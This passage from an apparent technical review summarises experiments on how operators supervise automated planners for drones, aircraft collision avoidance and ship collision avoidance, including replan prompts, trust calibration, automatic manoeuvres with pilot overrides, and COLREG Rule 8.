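Because so many participants had ignored the fixed intervals, Clare and colleagues gave operators a dial to set the interval between prompts anywhere from 1 to 360 seconds or turn the prompts off. Twenty-nine people each flew three 15-minute missions. The interval started at 30 seconds in one mission, 45 in another and 120 in the third, in varying order. Sixteen people had taken part in an earlier experiment on the simulator, and the rest practised for half an hour.

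Operators used the dial in 54 of the 87 missions. Where it started had a lasting effect.

| Result | Started at 30 s | Started at 45 s | Started at 120 s |
|---|---|---|---|
| Operators who never changed the setting | 12 of 29 | 13 of 29 | 8 of 29 |
| Median of the average setting during the mission | 30 s | 45 s | 93 s |
| Median final setting | 30 s | 45 s | 69 s |
| Mean final setting | 71 s | 81 s | 94 s |

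The medians leave out the few missions in which operators switched the prompts off. Clare and colleagues call the result a framing effect, meaning the starting value shaped what operators considered a suitable interval. Much of it may be inertia, since more than 40% of operators left the two shorter settings unchanged. Those who changed them often chose much longer intervals, which pulled the means far above the medians. Operators who started at 120 seconds tended to shorten the interval. In the earlier experiment, too, participants generally would not wait two minutes between replans, possibly because they were bored.

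The dial appears to have evened out the workload. Utilisation and operators' workload ratings did not differ significantly between the three starting points, whereas the fixed intervals had produced clear differences. However, the dial did not improve overall performance. Operators found the fewest targets and tracked them for the least time when the dial started at 30 seconds. They destroyed more hostile targets when it started at 45 seconds than at either other setting. The area covered did not differ significantly.

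The reason the 30-second start did harm is unclear. Operators looked at new schedules about equally often and were about equally busy whatever the starting interval. Each prompt came with a sound and a change of colour, so prompts may have interrupted operators even when they did not respond. But if frequent interruptions were the cause, the average interval during a mission should have correlated with performance, and it did not correlate with any measure of it. Differences between the missions may also have contributed, since Clare and colleagues describe the scenarios as different but similar in difficulty and do not say whether they paired every scenario with every starting interval.

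Maere, Clare and Cummings report in *Assessing Operator Strategies for Adjusting Replan Alerts in Controlling Multiple Unmanned Vehicles* that operators favoured particular intervals no matter where they started. This seems to contradict the framing effect, but the two findings are compatible if the preference is for how often people actually replan. The starting value changed the alert setting far more than it changed the average interval between replans.

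Maere and colleagues also found that more replanning led to more destroyed targets but worse tracking, so the best interval depends on the mission. A search team that must not lose sight of a lifeboat might prefer to replan less often than one that has to reach many places quickly.

Very long intervals are not necessarily dangerous. In Hart's *Assessing the impact of low workload in supervisory control of networked unmanned vehicles*, participants with a low workload performed better in some respects and worse in others than people with a moderate one. For a designer, the most useful result of the dial experiment is probably that so many people kept the default, because it means that an adjustable interval does not make up for a poor starting value.

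### When overruling the planner helps

The operators who worked with the prompts did better in 2010, but agreeing with the planner is not always wise. A planner can optimise only the goals and facts its designers gave it. It may send a drone to search an empty field because it has no record that the missing boat has a radio beacon. In such a case the operator helps by changing the plan.

Clare, Cummings and Repenning (2015), in *Influencing Trust for Human-Automation Collaborative Scheduling of Multiple Unmanned Vehicles*, tried to adjust operators' trust before the mission. Priming was meant to raise one group's trust in the automated planner, lower another's and leave a third's unchanged. It changed both operators' initial trust and their trust during the mission. Frequent players of computer and video games tended to trust the planner too much. The system performed 10% better with gamers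 whose trust had been lowered than with those whose trust had been raised.

Lower trust also had drawbacks. Among Clare's 48 participants, those primed to distrust the planner took 61% longer to answer a chat question five minutes into the mission than those primed to trust it, and 46% longer at eleven minutes. The other three tests of spare capacity showed no difference between the groups. The distrustful group also made more mistakes about when they were allowed to destroy targets. Clare thinks they probably had less attention to spare and missed or misunderstood an instruction. Checking a planner more closely takes time, and gamers may have had that time. People who played more games were busy for a smaller share of the mission, perhaps because they worked through the screens faster.

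Clare also showed participants a graph of their performance with a reference line for comparison. Those who saw a high line were 30% less confident afterwards than those who saw a low one, but they performed no better. Some were frustrated because they could not make the planner reach the line. A display that shows operators they are falling behind is of little use unless they can act on it.

An experiment with rescue robots suggests that a moderate level of intervention works best. In data Clare took from work by Gao, Cummings and Bertuccelli, pairs of operators supervised 24 simulated robots searching a building for victims. The robots planned their own routes, but operators could steer one at a time by hand. Operators who rarely steered by hand found significantly fewer victims than the others. Those who steered most often found no more victims than those who steered moderately often,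 and they felt under greater time pressure.

The operators steered by hand more in later trials. Many complained that the robots returned to places they had already searched and left others unexplored. The operators had good reason to trust the robots less, so steering by hand reflected sound judgement as much as distrust. People's own choices determined which group they fell into, so more skilful operators may simply have intervened more.

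Letting the operator set the planner's goals is another way to reduce disagreement. Changing a goal once may save the operator from rejecting a series of schedules that all pursue the wrong one. In the experiment by Clare, Cummings and colleagues, operators could choose either a single goal or any combination of equally weighted goals. With several goals, they had better situational awareness and more spare mental capacity, and they changed the goals less often. Mission performance did not differ significantly.

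### Schedule churning

Some new schedules are not worth an operator's attention. A planner that recalculates every few seconds may keep moving a task from one vehicle to another because of tiny changes in its data, which engineers call churning. A similar problem occurs with a single aircraft when bands turn it back and forth.

Suppose two drones hover on opposite sides of a target, drone A 10,000 m away and drone B 10,200 m away. They fly at 30 m per second and hover in place when they have no task. Every two seconds, the planner recalculates which drone is closer and sends that one. Every other position report places the target 150 m too close to B, which adds 150 m to A's apparent distance and takes 150 m off B's.

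| Time | Apparent distance from A | Apparent distance from B | Drone sent |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 s | 10,000 m | 10,200 m | A |
| 2 s | 10,090 m | 10,050 m | B |
| 4 s | 9,940 m | 10,140 m | A |
| 6 s | 10,030 m | 9,990 m | B |
| 8 s | 9,880 m | 10,080 m | A |

Each drone flies for two seconds and then stops for two. A drone reaches the target in about twice the normal time, and neither is free for other work. Every decision is correct according to the latest data. If the planner requested approval for each one, the operator would receive 30 useless prompts a minute.

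A switching penalty prevents this repeated reassignment. Suppose the planner reassigns the task only when the other drone is more than 100 m closer. At two seconds, B appears to be just 40 m closer, so the planner keeps A. A then continues towards the target, and its lead grows every second. This is hysteresis again, with a margin in metres instead of degrees. The planner will sometimes send a drone that has up to 100 m further to fly, but this is a small drawback.

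A planner can also recalculate less often. If it waited ten seconds, A would have flown 300 m, and the same position error would no longer make B look closer. Averaging several position reports has a similar effect, but it delays the response when the target really moves. A planner can also freeze tasks that are about to begin, so that a drone one minute from its target completes its task. The freeze needs an exception for emergencies, since something more urgent may come up during that minute.

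The MIT simulator does not prompt the operator about many small changes. The operator approves the list of tasks, and the vehicles decide among themselves who does what. They may swap tasks without approval if this does not affect the overall quality of the plan. They can still swap often, however, and an operator who sees them change direction without explanation may begin to doubt the plan.

The fixed interval between prompts, like NASA's five-second limit on heading updates, caps the number of changes regardless of their importance. With a margin, the green button would appear only when a new schedule was clearly better than the old one, so operators would receive fewer prompts in quiet periods and could still get an important one immediately.

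### Traffic alerts for one, three and five aircraft

Pilots cannot put off a traffic alert until a convenient moment, as they can a new schedule. In *A Detect and Avoid System in the Context of Multiple-Unmanned Aircraft Systems*, Monk, Rorie and colleagues tested how pilots handled such alerts while supervising one, three or five simulated MQ-9s. There were sixteen pilots according to the abstract, but fifteen according to the method section and statistics. Each pilot flew three 40-minute scenarios, one with each number of aircraft. The system used the first-generation alerts, including the warning at 25 seconds.

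The pilots sent aircraft to circle over marked areas for four or five minutes, timed each visit with an on-screen stopwatch, and then chose the next area. The traffic display showed alerts for only one aircraft at a time. For the others, the pilot heard the alert and saw a banner on a small panel, and had to click on it before sending a manoeuvre.

| Result | 1 aircraft | 3 aircraft | 5 aircraft |
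|---|---|---|---|
| Mean response to a corrective alert | 15.7 s | 19.9 s | 19.2 s |
| Mean response to a warning | 8.6 s | 10.1 s | 11.2 s |
| Losses of DAA well clear | 0 of 86 | 1 of 90 | 2 of 89 |
| Mean time before sending the aircraft back to its route | 46 s | 60 s | 70 s |
| Mean extra time spent circling | 16 s | 76 s | 214 s |
| Mean number of visits completed | 2.9 | 9.3 | 12.7 |

Pilots avoided a loss of well clear in 99% of the conflicts, and only one of the three losses came from a late response. In the other two, pilots returned to course too soon, the same mistake that led to lost separation in the ACAS Xu simulation.

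When a single alert concerned an aircraft that was not on the main display, the extra click and change of view added only two or three seconds to the response. The delay was much greater when two aircraft had corrective alerts at once. Pilots responded to the aircraft on the display after about 17 seconds and to the other after 28 to 30, dealing with one conflict and then the next, as in the queueing model. A corrective alert that begins with the full 55 seconds of notice becomes a warning after about 30 seconds, and some pilots did not notice the second conflict until they heard that warning.

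The scenarios contained six scripted conflicts whether the pilot had one aircraft or five. The experiment therefore measured the effect of dividing attention between more aircraft, but not the effect of the extra alerts that more aircraft would bring. Six conflicts in 40 minutes is nine an hour. If each of five aircraft met traffic at that rate, the pilot would face 45 conflicts an hour. If each conflict occupied the pilot for one minute, from the alert to the return to course, conflicts alone would take up 75% of the pilot's time, compared with 15% at the experiment's rate. The rate of lost separation with five aircraft, which was low in the experiment, may not stay low with that many conflicts.

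Performance suffered most on tasks that had no alert. Monk and colleagues found that controlling several aircraft significantly delayed these tasks. Pilots with five aircraft left them circling for more than three and a half minutes too long on average. They also took longer to send an aircraft back to its route, because they had turned to other aircraft during the avoidance manoeuvre and no sound signalled that the conflict was over. A "clear of conflict" message would make advisories more frequent, but it might reduce the pilot's workload, since the pilot would no longer have to remember which aircraft was waiting.

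Pilots still completed more visits in total when they had more aircraft. They averaged 2.9 visits per aircraft with one, 3.1 with three and 2.5 with five. The fourth and fifth aircraft added about 1.7 visits each, little more than half the average per aircraft with one or three. Pilots said three was about the most they could comfortably manage on their own.

That limit depends on this control station as much as on the pilots. The pilots had to time each visit with a stopwatch and send every aircraft to its next area by hand. Many wanted to set routes and circling times in advance, and wanted the display to switch automatically to an aircraft with an alert. A better display could raise the limit, as it did in Porat and colleagues' health checks. A count of aircraft per operator is therefore hard to interpret without knowing which tasks the software leaves to the operator.

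### Sharing aircraft within a team

A company can let a team of operators share all its aircraft instead of giving each operator a fixed group. Researchers write this as m:N, for *m* operators and *N* aircraft. The main advantage is that an advisory can go to whoever is free.

If two operators separately supervise six vehicles each, with four advisories per vehicle per hour and widely varying response times that average 90 seconds, each operator is busy 60% of the time and an advisory waits 135 seconds on average. If they share all 12 vehicles, each is still busy 60% of the time, but the average wait falls to 51 seconds because an advisory waits only when both operators are busy.

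The gain from sharing depends on how quickly an operator can take over an unfamiliar vehicle. If sharing adds 15 seconds to every response, the average wait is 101 seconds, still shorter than with separate fleets. If it adds 30 seconds, utilisation rises to 80% and the wait to 213 seconds, so separate fleets would be better. The calculation also assumes that two operators never answer the same advisory, and that neither ignores one because they expect the other to answer it.

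In *Operator Workload and Task Allocation in m:N Operational Architectures of Uncrewed Aerial Systems*, Zhang, Chen and colleagues, two of them from NASA, asked ten drone operators which work they would leave to automation. The operators watched videos of either 6 or 12 drones delivering packages and rated each of five delivery stages from 0 (manual only) to 100 (automation only).

Participants leaned towards automation throughout, most strongly for departure and the flight out and for the return, which both averaged 84. For the delivery, when someone has to check that the surroundings are safe, the average was 66, not significantly different from no preference. Those who trusted automation more wanted it to do more of the work in these three stages. Trust did not predict preferences for the two planning stages before take-off, when there is more time to correct a mistake.

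Doubling the number of drones from 6 to 12 made no significant difference to participants' preferences or reported workload. This does not show that 12 drones are as easy to supervise as 6, because participants only had to watch the drones, not control them. Zhang and colleagues also acknowledge that the study had little statistical power with only ten participants. Some participants said that 6 drones were already too many, and one put the limit at 4.

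The participants also did not share control of the drones with anyone, although the researchers had shared control in mind. The participants' answers describe what individuals would like to delegate. They do not show whether a busy operator with high trust would stop checking the automation, or how two operators would divide a sudden run of advisories.

### American limits on aircraft per operator

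Under Part 107, the FAA's rules for small drones, one person may act as remote pilot of only one aircraft at a time unless the FAA grants a waiver. In August 2025 the FAA proposed separate rules, Part 108, for flights beyond the pilot's visual line of sight. For package delivery under a permit, the proposal would limit each company to 100 active aircraft. The final rule may change that figure, and the limit does not determine how many aircraft each person supervises.

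The earlier arithmetic gives an estimate of how many operators such a fleet would need. If all 100 aircraft were flying, and each sent four advisories an hour that took 90 seconds to answer, the operators would have ten hours of work every hour. To keep utilisation at or below 70%, the company would need 15 operators on duty, with six or seven aircraft each. For one person to supervise 20 aircraft at the same utilisation, each aircraft could send no more than 1.4 advisories an hour.

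## Letting the aircraft carry out the avoidance manoeuvre itself

An operator supervising several aircraft has fewer advisories to answer if each aircraft carries out its own resolution advisories. The operator then watches the manoeuvre and stops it if necessary. This saves time when time is short, but the aircraft may act on bad advice before anyone has judged it.

### Five seconds, less the link delay

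Even with prefilled commands, NASA's remote pilots used more than half of the five seconds allowed for an initial resolution advisory. The command must then travel to the aircraft, which adds up to two seconds over a satellite link, according to Kenny and Fern's *Varying Levels of Automation on UAS Operator Responses to Traffic Resolution Advisories*. The table adds the full two seconds to the pilots' average times. The times for commands entered by hand come from an earlier NASA engineering analysis, reported by Sadler, Rorie and colleagues (2020) in *Display and Automation Considerations for the Airborne Collision Avoidance System Xu*.

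| Response | Pilot's average | With a 2 s link delay | Allowed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Initial command, prefilled | 2.9 s | 4.9 s | 5 s |
| Later command, prefilled | 2.7 s | 4.7 s | 2.5 s |
| Climb or descent, entered by hand | 4.5 s | 6.5 s | 5 s |
| Turn, entered by hand | 7.4 s | 9.4 s | 5 s |

Only the first row meets its limit, and only on average, so many individual responses would be late. Software on the aircraft doesn't need the link, so it can carry out the manoeuvre even when the link has failed. In NASA's helicopter tests it began the manoeuvre within one second, about four seconds sooner than the best case in the table. An aircraft climbing at 1,000 ft per minute gains about 65 ft in that time, roughly two thirds of the vertical limit for a near mid-air collision, so the difference can matter in a close encounter. The software can also follow every heading update, leaving the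 operator free to use the radio.

However, the software also follows updates that a pilot would have been right to ignore. If the tracker wrongly estimates the path of a turning intruder, the aircraft flies the wrong advice at once. If the software has no terrain data, it may descend towards a hill. A controller who doesn't know about the advisory may be directing other traffic into the same airspace, or may give a contrary instruction. In the 2002 collision over Überlingen in Germany, one crew followed a controller's instruction to descend instead of their collision-avoidance system's advisory to climb. Automatic execution would prevent that mistake, but it would not give the controller advance notice of the manoeuvre.

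### Four levels of automation

Kenny and Fern tested how much automation helps. Six licensed pilots, none with experience of unmanned aircraft, each flew four 45-minute simulated missions in the busy airspace around Los Angeles. They followed a route, talked to air traffic control and received climb and descend advisories from TCAS II. Each mission had a different way of responding:

- *Manual*: the pilot clicked on the next waypoint and typed in a new altitude.
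- *Knobs*: the pilot changed the altitude on a control page meant to be quicker.
- *Management by exception*: the pilot accepted or rejected a proposed altitude, and the software applied it if the pilot did nothing for five seconds.
- *Fully automated*: the software changed the altitude and displayed a message about it.

The fully automated version required no response, so the table leaves it out.

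| Result | Manual | Knobs | Management by exception |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mean response time | 10.8 s | 12.2 s | 3.5 s |
| Advisories that received a response | 86% | 74% | 96% |
| Advisories followed correctly | 74% | 64% | 90% |

The difference in response rates was not statistically significant, but the other two measures favoured management by exception. Part of this advantage arose because the software acted for the pilot after about five seconds, which limited how long a response could take. Kenny and Fern acknowledge that these timeouts may also have raised compliance, so the 90% may include manoeuvres that no pilot chose.

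The Knobs control page, which was meant to be quick, did worst. Pilots complained that the manual and Knobs versions took too long, and they began changing the route before an advisory arrived. They did this in 42% of responses with Knobs and 6% under management by exception. Starting early is a reasonable way to cope with slow controls, but the pilot may already be climbing when an advisory to descend arrives.

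When pilots did not comply, they had sometimes judged that there would be no collision, sometimes turned instead of changing height, and sometimes entered the wrong altitude by accident. Automating the manoeuvre removes the accidental errors, but it also removes the pilot's judgement in the other two cases.

Kenny and Fern conclude that operators should keep the ability to override, partly because workload was lower under management by exception than with full automation. The published ratings hardly support that reason. On a ten-point scale, physical demand was only slightly lower under management by exception than with full automation (2.2 versus 2.3), and time pressure was higher (4.4 versus 3.9). An override may still be justified, but this experiment did not test whether it is, because the software always carried out the advisory correctly.

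### Helicopter pilots and ACAS Xr

ACAS Xr is the version of ACAS X for helicopters and for electric aircraft that take off vertically. In *Helicopter Pilot Assessments of the Airborne Collision Avoidance System XR*, Smith, Rorie and colleagues compared manual and automatic responses in a simulated cockpit. Twelve helicopter pilots each flew ten encounters by hand and ten in which the aircraft responded by itself. In both conditions they had to ignore the earlier corrective alert and wait for the resolution advisory. They could stop an automatic manoeuvre by moving the control stick and restart it with a button while the advisory lasted.

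| Result | Manual | Automatic |
|---|---|---|
| Start of manoeuvre | 2.05 s on average | within 1 s |
| Lost DAA well clear | 65 of 120 | 68 of 120 |
| Mean heading change | 95° | 83° |
| Mean duration of turns | 32 s | 37 s |
| Workload, from 6 (lowest) to 42 | 12.4 | 11.5 |
| Advisories that pilots contradicted | 8 | 9 |
| Pilots who preferred it | 5 of 12 | 7 of 12 |

The second saved by automatic execution made no visible difference to separation, but letting pilots act earlier, on the corrective alert, improved it greatly. Each pilot flew ten further encounters, manoeuvring by hand as soon as that alert appeared, and they lost well clear in only 9 of 120. The encounters were not identical, so the comparison is rough, but it suggests that an earlier response helps more than automatic execution.

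Turns were larger when pilots flew by hand because they turned faster than the standard 3° per second. They came close to the target heading sooner, and the software then issued a new one. Automation turned the aircraft more gently but still took it 83° off course on average. Nine of the 12 pilots said horizontal advisories lasted too long, changed too often or demanded excessive turns. Automatic execution saves pilots the work of following such advice but does not improve the advice.

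Pilots stopped 8 of the 120 automatic avoidance manoeuvres, most often because the aircraft was getting too close to the ground. This version of the software had no terrain data, and Smith and Rorie say in *Helicopter Pilot Evaluations of the Airborne Collision Avoidance System Xr* that this led pilots to distrust the system and therefore override it. But a pilot who can see the ground would be right to stop the descent even if the system were trustworthy in other respects. Pilots contradicted advisories about as often in automatic flight as when flying by hand, so there is no sign that automation made them passive, though with an encounter every five minutes they had little chance to become so.

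Pilots may still refuse to descend near the ground even when the software has terrain data. In a later simulation, reported by Rorie, Smith and colleagues in *Assessing Helicopter Pilots’ Detect and Avoid and Collision Avoidance Performance*, six helicopter pilots responded by hand to two versions of ACAS Xr. The version for pilots on board gave no descend commands below 750 ft above the ground. The version designed mainly for remote pilots treated the ground as another obstacle and allowed lower descents. When the aircraft was hovering, pilots failed to comply fully with 13% of advisories from the first version and 46% from the second. Whenever pilots did not comply fully with the second version, they levelled off or climbed because of the ground while the software was still commanding a descent.

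Automatic execution would have continued those descents unless the pilot intervened. Perhaps the software left enough room and the pilots were too cautious, but a remote pilot who cannot look out of the window would find it harder to tell.

### A flight test without overrides

In October 2023, NASA tested automatic avoidance manoeuvres in a real helicopter over Long Island Sound. Rorie and Smith's *Detect and Avoid and Collision Avoidance Flight Test Results with ACAS Xr* reports on 33 planned encounters with a second helicopter, 12 of them with automatic responses to resolution advisories. Two NASA test pilots took turns at the controls, with a safety pilot beside them. They could override the system with a button or by moving the controls, but they never did.

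In one encounter, the software commanded a right turn that grew to 122° and took the helicopter in the same direction as the intruder. In two others, it commanded a climb, changed to level flight after a few seconds and then commanded a climb again. The pilots thought the helicopter had not gained enough separation to stop climbing, and said the repeated changes made the system seem unreliable. On another occasion, the automation kept turning the helicopter after the software had withdrawn the turn command, which the pilot reported by radio.

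Rorie and Smith suggest that the pilots may have let the manoeuvres continue because they could see the intruder, knew the test conditions and never felt that safety had deteriorated enough to intervene, so their acceptance does not show that they trusted the advice. A remote pilot would have only the display to go by. In another encounter, the software stopped the helicopter's descent while the intruder was still descending towards it, and the test conductor ended the run.

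These tests provide little evidence about sensor faults. Both helicopter simulations gave ACAS Xr perfect data, and the intruder in the flight test broadcast its position. None of the tests showed how quickly a pilot notices that an aircraft is avoiding something that isn't there, or is turning the wrong way because of a bad radar track.

### What carries over to remote pilots

The helicopter pilots' response times do not transfer well to remote operation. The pilots had a stick in their hands and no controller to consult, and in the first simulation they were responding to one advisory after another. Smith and colleagues say these times are probably the fastest one could reasonably expect with those controls. The pilots' reasons for overriding the software are more useful, because it does not account for terrain and turns excessively wherever the pilot sits.

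The closest evidence on remote pilots comes from the second part of the study by Sadler and colleagues, in which five pilots tried automatic avoidance with ACAS Xu, with and without an automatic return to course. Three reported high comfort with automatic avoidance and two reported low. Four were comfortable with the automatic return and one was not. The helicopter pilots, by contrast, rated automatic avoidance as more effective and less risky than the return. With only five remote pilots and 12 helicopter pilots, this difference may mean little.

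The five pilots liked full automation best when a spoken message announced the change from avoidance to return. Automatic avoidance alone came second, and full automation without the message came last. They apparently valued the automatic return only if they knew when it had begun. In a presentation on the same work, NASA also concluded that the display of the automation's state needed improvement.

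### Controllers in the Dutch simulations

An automatic manoeuvre also affects the air traffic controller, whom NASA's helicopter studies left out. In *Testing Operating Procedures for Large UAS with Detect and Avoid Capabilities*, Bleakley and Sunil describe simulations around Rotterdam airport with an MQ-9 pilot, three retired controllers and five pilots who flew the other traffic. The drone, a SkyGuardian with a 24 m wingspan, carried out TCAS II advisories by itself. Its manufacturer, General Atomics, paid for the research and employs Bleakley.

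In one scenario, the drone lost its link soon after take-off. It switched its transponder to the lost-link code and followed a preset route at 3,000 ft. About 20 seconds later, the remote pilot telephoned the approach controller to confirm what the drone would do. A departing Boeing 737 then came into conflict with it, and the airliner's pilot ignored a resolution advisory, as the researchers had instructed. The drone descended, and without a link the remote pilot could not have commanded or stopped that descent. Once clear of the conflict, the drone climbed back to 3,000 ft and continued on its route.

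The controllers preferred this automatic return to the approved altitude. A drone that stayed at its new height could come into conflict with other traffic, and the controller would have no way to instruct it. Controllers could also see on their radar that an advisory was in progress and whether it was to climb or descend, which controllers in the Netherlands cannot normally see. Without this, the automatic descent would probably have surprised them more.

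The clearest case of surprise came from a manoeuvre the pilot flew by hand. An airliner began its descent too early, and the drone's first alert came only 18 seconds before the two aircraft would be closest. The remote pilot turned left without waiting for a clearance. A few seconds later, TCAS issued a "monitor vertical speed" advisory, which usually requires no action, but he missed it and kept turning. The airliner had meanwhile received its own advisory and was climbing away.

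The drone went three miles off course. The controller could see that a resolution advisory was active, expected the drone to change height, and was surprised when it turned. Bleakley and Sunil judge that the turn turned out to be unnecessary, but they calculate that it increased the closest distance from 0.3 to 0.7 nautical miles. It would have kept the aircraft apart even if the airliner had ignored its advisory, so the pilot's decision was sound given what he knew. He asked afterwards whether he should have stopped turning when the advisory appeared. A takeover rule would need to cover this, because automatic execution doesn't resolve it when the advisory contains no manoeuvre.

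The experiments used a few scripted scenarios and one remote pilot, who knew in advance about the conflicts described here. That is too little evidence for Bleakley and Sunil's claim that the experiments "proved" suitably equipped drones can safely join existing traffic. The simulations are better evidence about procedures, such as what controllers expect a drone to do after an advisory.

### A fighter that waits until the last moment

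The US Air Force began fielding the Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance System (Auto GCAS) on the F-16 fighter in 2014, mainly to save pilots who had lost consciousness or become disoriented. The system compares the aircraft's predicted path with a stored terrain map. If the aircraft is about to hit the ground and the pilot has not reacted, the system rolls it upright, pulls up hard and then returns control to the pilot. The pilot can override the system.

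Its designers ranked preventing collisions third, after doing no harm and not impeding the pilot. Fighter pilots dive towards the ground on purpose and would soon switch off a system that interrupted them. An automatic recovery therefore counts as a nuisance if it starts while a competent pilot could still be planning to pull out. To avoid this, the system waits until there is almost no time left to pull out.

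A simplified calculation shows why the system can wait before taking over. Suppose a fighter is diving at 30° and 400 knots. A pull-up at 5 g, five times the force of gravity, takes about 470 ft of height, while a gentler one at 3 g takes about 930 ft. The aircraft descends the extra 460 ft in roughly 1.4 seconds, so a pilot who prefers the gentler recovery has to begin it that much earlier than the system needs to act. If the pilot has still done nothing when the system needs to act, the inaction is unlikely to be deliberate.

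Field studies suggest that this restraint helped to win pilots' trust. *Trust-Based Analysis of an Air Force Collision Avoidance System* (Lyons, Ho and colleagues, 2016) found that test pilots' trust depended on the absence of nuisance activations, on recoveries that resembled a pilot's own, and on training that demonstrated the system's reliability. *A Longitudinal Field Study of Auto-GCAS Acceptance and Trust* (Ho, Sadler and colleagues, 2017) reported interviews with F-16 pilots, who generally trusted the system but remained sceptical of it. Reports of lives saved strengthened their trust. The study also found that a display cue showing that a recovery was near could change how pilots flew. Interviews cannot show how often pilots would have been right to override the system.

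A large drone avoiding another aircraft cannot wait as long as a fighter avoiding the ground. The ground stays where the map shows it, but another aircraft may turn, and a drone cannot pull up nearly as sharply as a fighter. The simulated SkyGuardian responded to an initial advisory at 500 ft per minute, and at that rate it takes 54 seconds to gain 450 ft. The drone must therefore start manoeuvring while the outcome is still uncertain, so some of its automatic manoeuvres will prove unnecessary. The American standard still restricts automatic execution to resolution advisories and assumes that pilots respond to corrective alerts themselves.

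### Override, announcement and return to course

Kenny and Fern's system let the pilot veto a manoeuvre before it began, while NASA's started the manoeuvre and let the pilot stop it afterwards. Even if the pilot agrees and does nothing, the veto period delays the manoeuvre by five seconds, which loses 83 ft of climb at 1,000 ft per minute. That delay uses up the whole response time, so starting the manoeuvre immediately suits a resolution advisory better, and a veto period suits less urgent proposals, such as a new route.

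Letting the drone act first also has a drawback, because a remote pilot can shorten a bad manoeuvre but cannot prevent it. Suppose the drone begins to manoeuvre one second after the advisory, the pilot decides to stop it at five seconds, and the command arrives at seven. By then the drone has turned 18° or descended 100 ft. The pilot cannot intervene at all if the link is down or if they are busy with another aircraft. The software therefore needs its own terrain data and must stop descents early enough for pilots to accept, rather than rely on the pilot to stop them.

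Overriding the automation should take a single action. According to Smith and colleagues, pilots in the earlier ACAS Xu study wanted to disengage it just by moving the stick. A station with a mouse and keyboard needs one button that is always in the same place. Designers also have to decide what the aircraft does after an override. Levelling off is a sensible default near the ground, but it may be dangerous if the other aircraft is at the same height. The station should therefore keep showing the advisory and let the pilot re-engage the automation, as the helicopter pilots could.

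Unlike a fighter pilot, who feels the aircraft pull up, a remote pilot feels nothing and may be looking at another screen. The station should therefore announce when the aircraft takes control, name the manoeuvre and announce when it ends. It should also show what the aircraft is doing beside what the software has commanded, which could help the pilot spot a fault like the one in the flight test, when the turn continued after its command had ended.

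The return to course needs as much care as the avoidance. In the first ACAS Xr simulation, the aircraft returned to its route five seconds after it was clear of the conflict and all the bands had disappeared. Pilots stopped 14 of 120 automatic returns, compared with 8 of 120 avoidance manoeuvres. They usually stopped a return because the autopilot was going to keep turning in the same direction, through a full circle, which could put the aircraft back on a collision course. But all four of the most serious losses of well clear in that study happened when a pilot tried to return too early, and one of them was in the automatic condition.

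So neither the pilot nor a simple timer is reliable alone. The software could check turns in both directions against the intruder's position and propose a safe way back. A drone in controlled airspace may manoeuvre for a resolution advisory without permission, but it needs a clearance to return, so the pilot still has a role. While the link works, the aircraft could level off after the conflict, as the helicopter did in the flight test, and wait for the pilot to obtain the clearance and approve the proposed route. If the pilot is responsible for several aircraft, it would also have to remind the pilot that it was waiting. If the link is down, nobody can request a clearance, and the aircraft should return by itself to the altitude the controller already expects.

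## Collision-avoidance advice at sea

A ship's manoeuvre concerns every crew nearby, whereas a drone's sudden manoeuvre concerns a controller and perhaps one other pilot. The nearby crews have to work out what the ship will do next. They can call it by radio, but mostly they watch its lights, bearing and radar track. If software turns the ship a few degrees, then a few more, then back again, the ship becomes hard for its operator to supervise and for other crews to predict.

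### What Rule 8 asks for

The International Regulations for Preventing Collisions at Sea, or COLREGs, date from 1972. When two ships are crossing, the ship that has the other on its starboard (right) side must give way and should avoid passing ahead. The other is the stand-on vessel, which holds its course and speed. An overtaking ship also gives way, and two ships meeting head-on both turn to starboard.

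The stand-on crew can safely hold their course only if they can see that the give-way ship has acted. Rule 17 allows them to manoeuvre once it becomes apparent that the give-way ship is not taking proper action, and requires them to once that ship can no longer prevent a collision by itself. If the give-way ship turns too slightly to notice, the stand-on crew may conclude that it has done nothing and manoeuvre too.

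Rule 8 of the COLREGs requires action in ample time and, where circumstances allow, a change of course or speed "large enough to be readily apparent" by eye or on radar. It also warns against a succession of small alterations, but gives no figures. Vasanthan, van de Merwe and colleagues (2025), in *The Challenges of Building Trust in Autonomous Navigation Systems*, explain that the COLREGs are deliberately flexible so that they fit many situations. Researchers have tried to express the rules in formal logic and penalty scores, but turning phrases like "readily apparent" into test criteria remains difficult.

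Suppose a container ship travelling at 20 knots has to give way to a tanker crossing from starboard at a right angle at 14.5 knots. If neither acts, they will collide. The table shows the smallest starboard turn that would make the container ship miss the tanker by one nautical mile, ignoring the time the ship takes to turn.

| Time left | Distance apart | Smallest sufficient turn |
|---|---|---|
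| 18 min | 7.4 nautical miles | 12° |
| 12 min | 4.9 nautical miles | 18° |
| 6 min | 2.5 nautical miles | 38° |
| 3 min | 1.2 nautical miles | 90° |

A ship that acts earlier can make a smaller turn, but a smaller turn is harder to see. With 12 minutes left, a 5° turn would change the predicted closest distance from zero to about 0.28 nautical miles. The performance standard for radar plotting allows an error of 0.3 nautical miles in that prediction (Weber, Sanchez-Heres and Sjöblom, 2023, *COLREG 2*). The tanker's crew might therefore be unable to tell such a turn from noise.

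Weber and colleagues cite Cockcroft and Lameijer, who advise in their guide to the rules that the give-way ship turn until the other vessel lies on its opposite bow. At night, the other crew then see a sidelight of a different colour. In the example, the tanker is 36° to starboard, so the container ship should turn by more than 36° even with 18 minutes left. It can then come back gradually as it passes astern. Software that calculates only the shortest safe detour would choose 12°, which gives the required distance but signals the turn poorly to the other crew.

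### A cost for changing course

Software can take Rule 8 into account by charging for changes of course. Johansen, Perez and Cristofaro published a widely used planner of this kind in 2016, under the name simulation-based model predictive control. Jose, Madsen and colleagues (2026), in *Why This Avoidance Maneuver?*, describe a version that works as follows:

1. The planner lists candidate manoeuvres, each a fixed change to the course and speed that the autopilot would otherwise follow.
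2. It simulates the ship's path for each candidate and predicts where the other vessels will go.
3. It adds up the costs of each path and selects the lowest total.
4. The ship follows that path for five seconds, and the planner starts again.

There are seven costs, which fall into four groups:

total cost = collision risk + collision rules + departure from the planned course and speed + change from the previous course and speed

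The last group keeps the ship steady. Suppose a ship has turned 30° to starboard of its route to avoid a crossing vessel, and the planner is comparing that course with a turn of only 15°. In this invented example, each degree off the route adds a penalty of 0.2, and each degree of course change adds 0.1. Neither course breaks a rule, and the speed stays the same.

| Cost | Hold 30° | Ease to 15° |
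|---|---|---|
| Collision risk | 4.0 | 6.0 |
| Departure from route | 6.0 | 3.0 |
| Total without a change cost | 10.0 | 9.0 |
| Change of course | 0 | 1.5 |
| Total | 10.0 | 10.5 |

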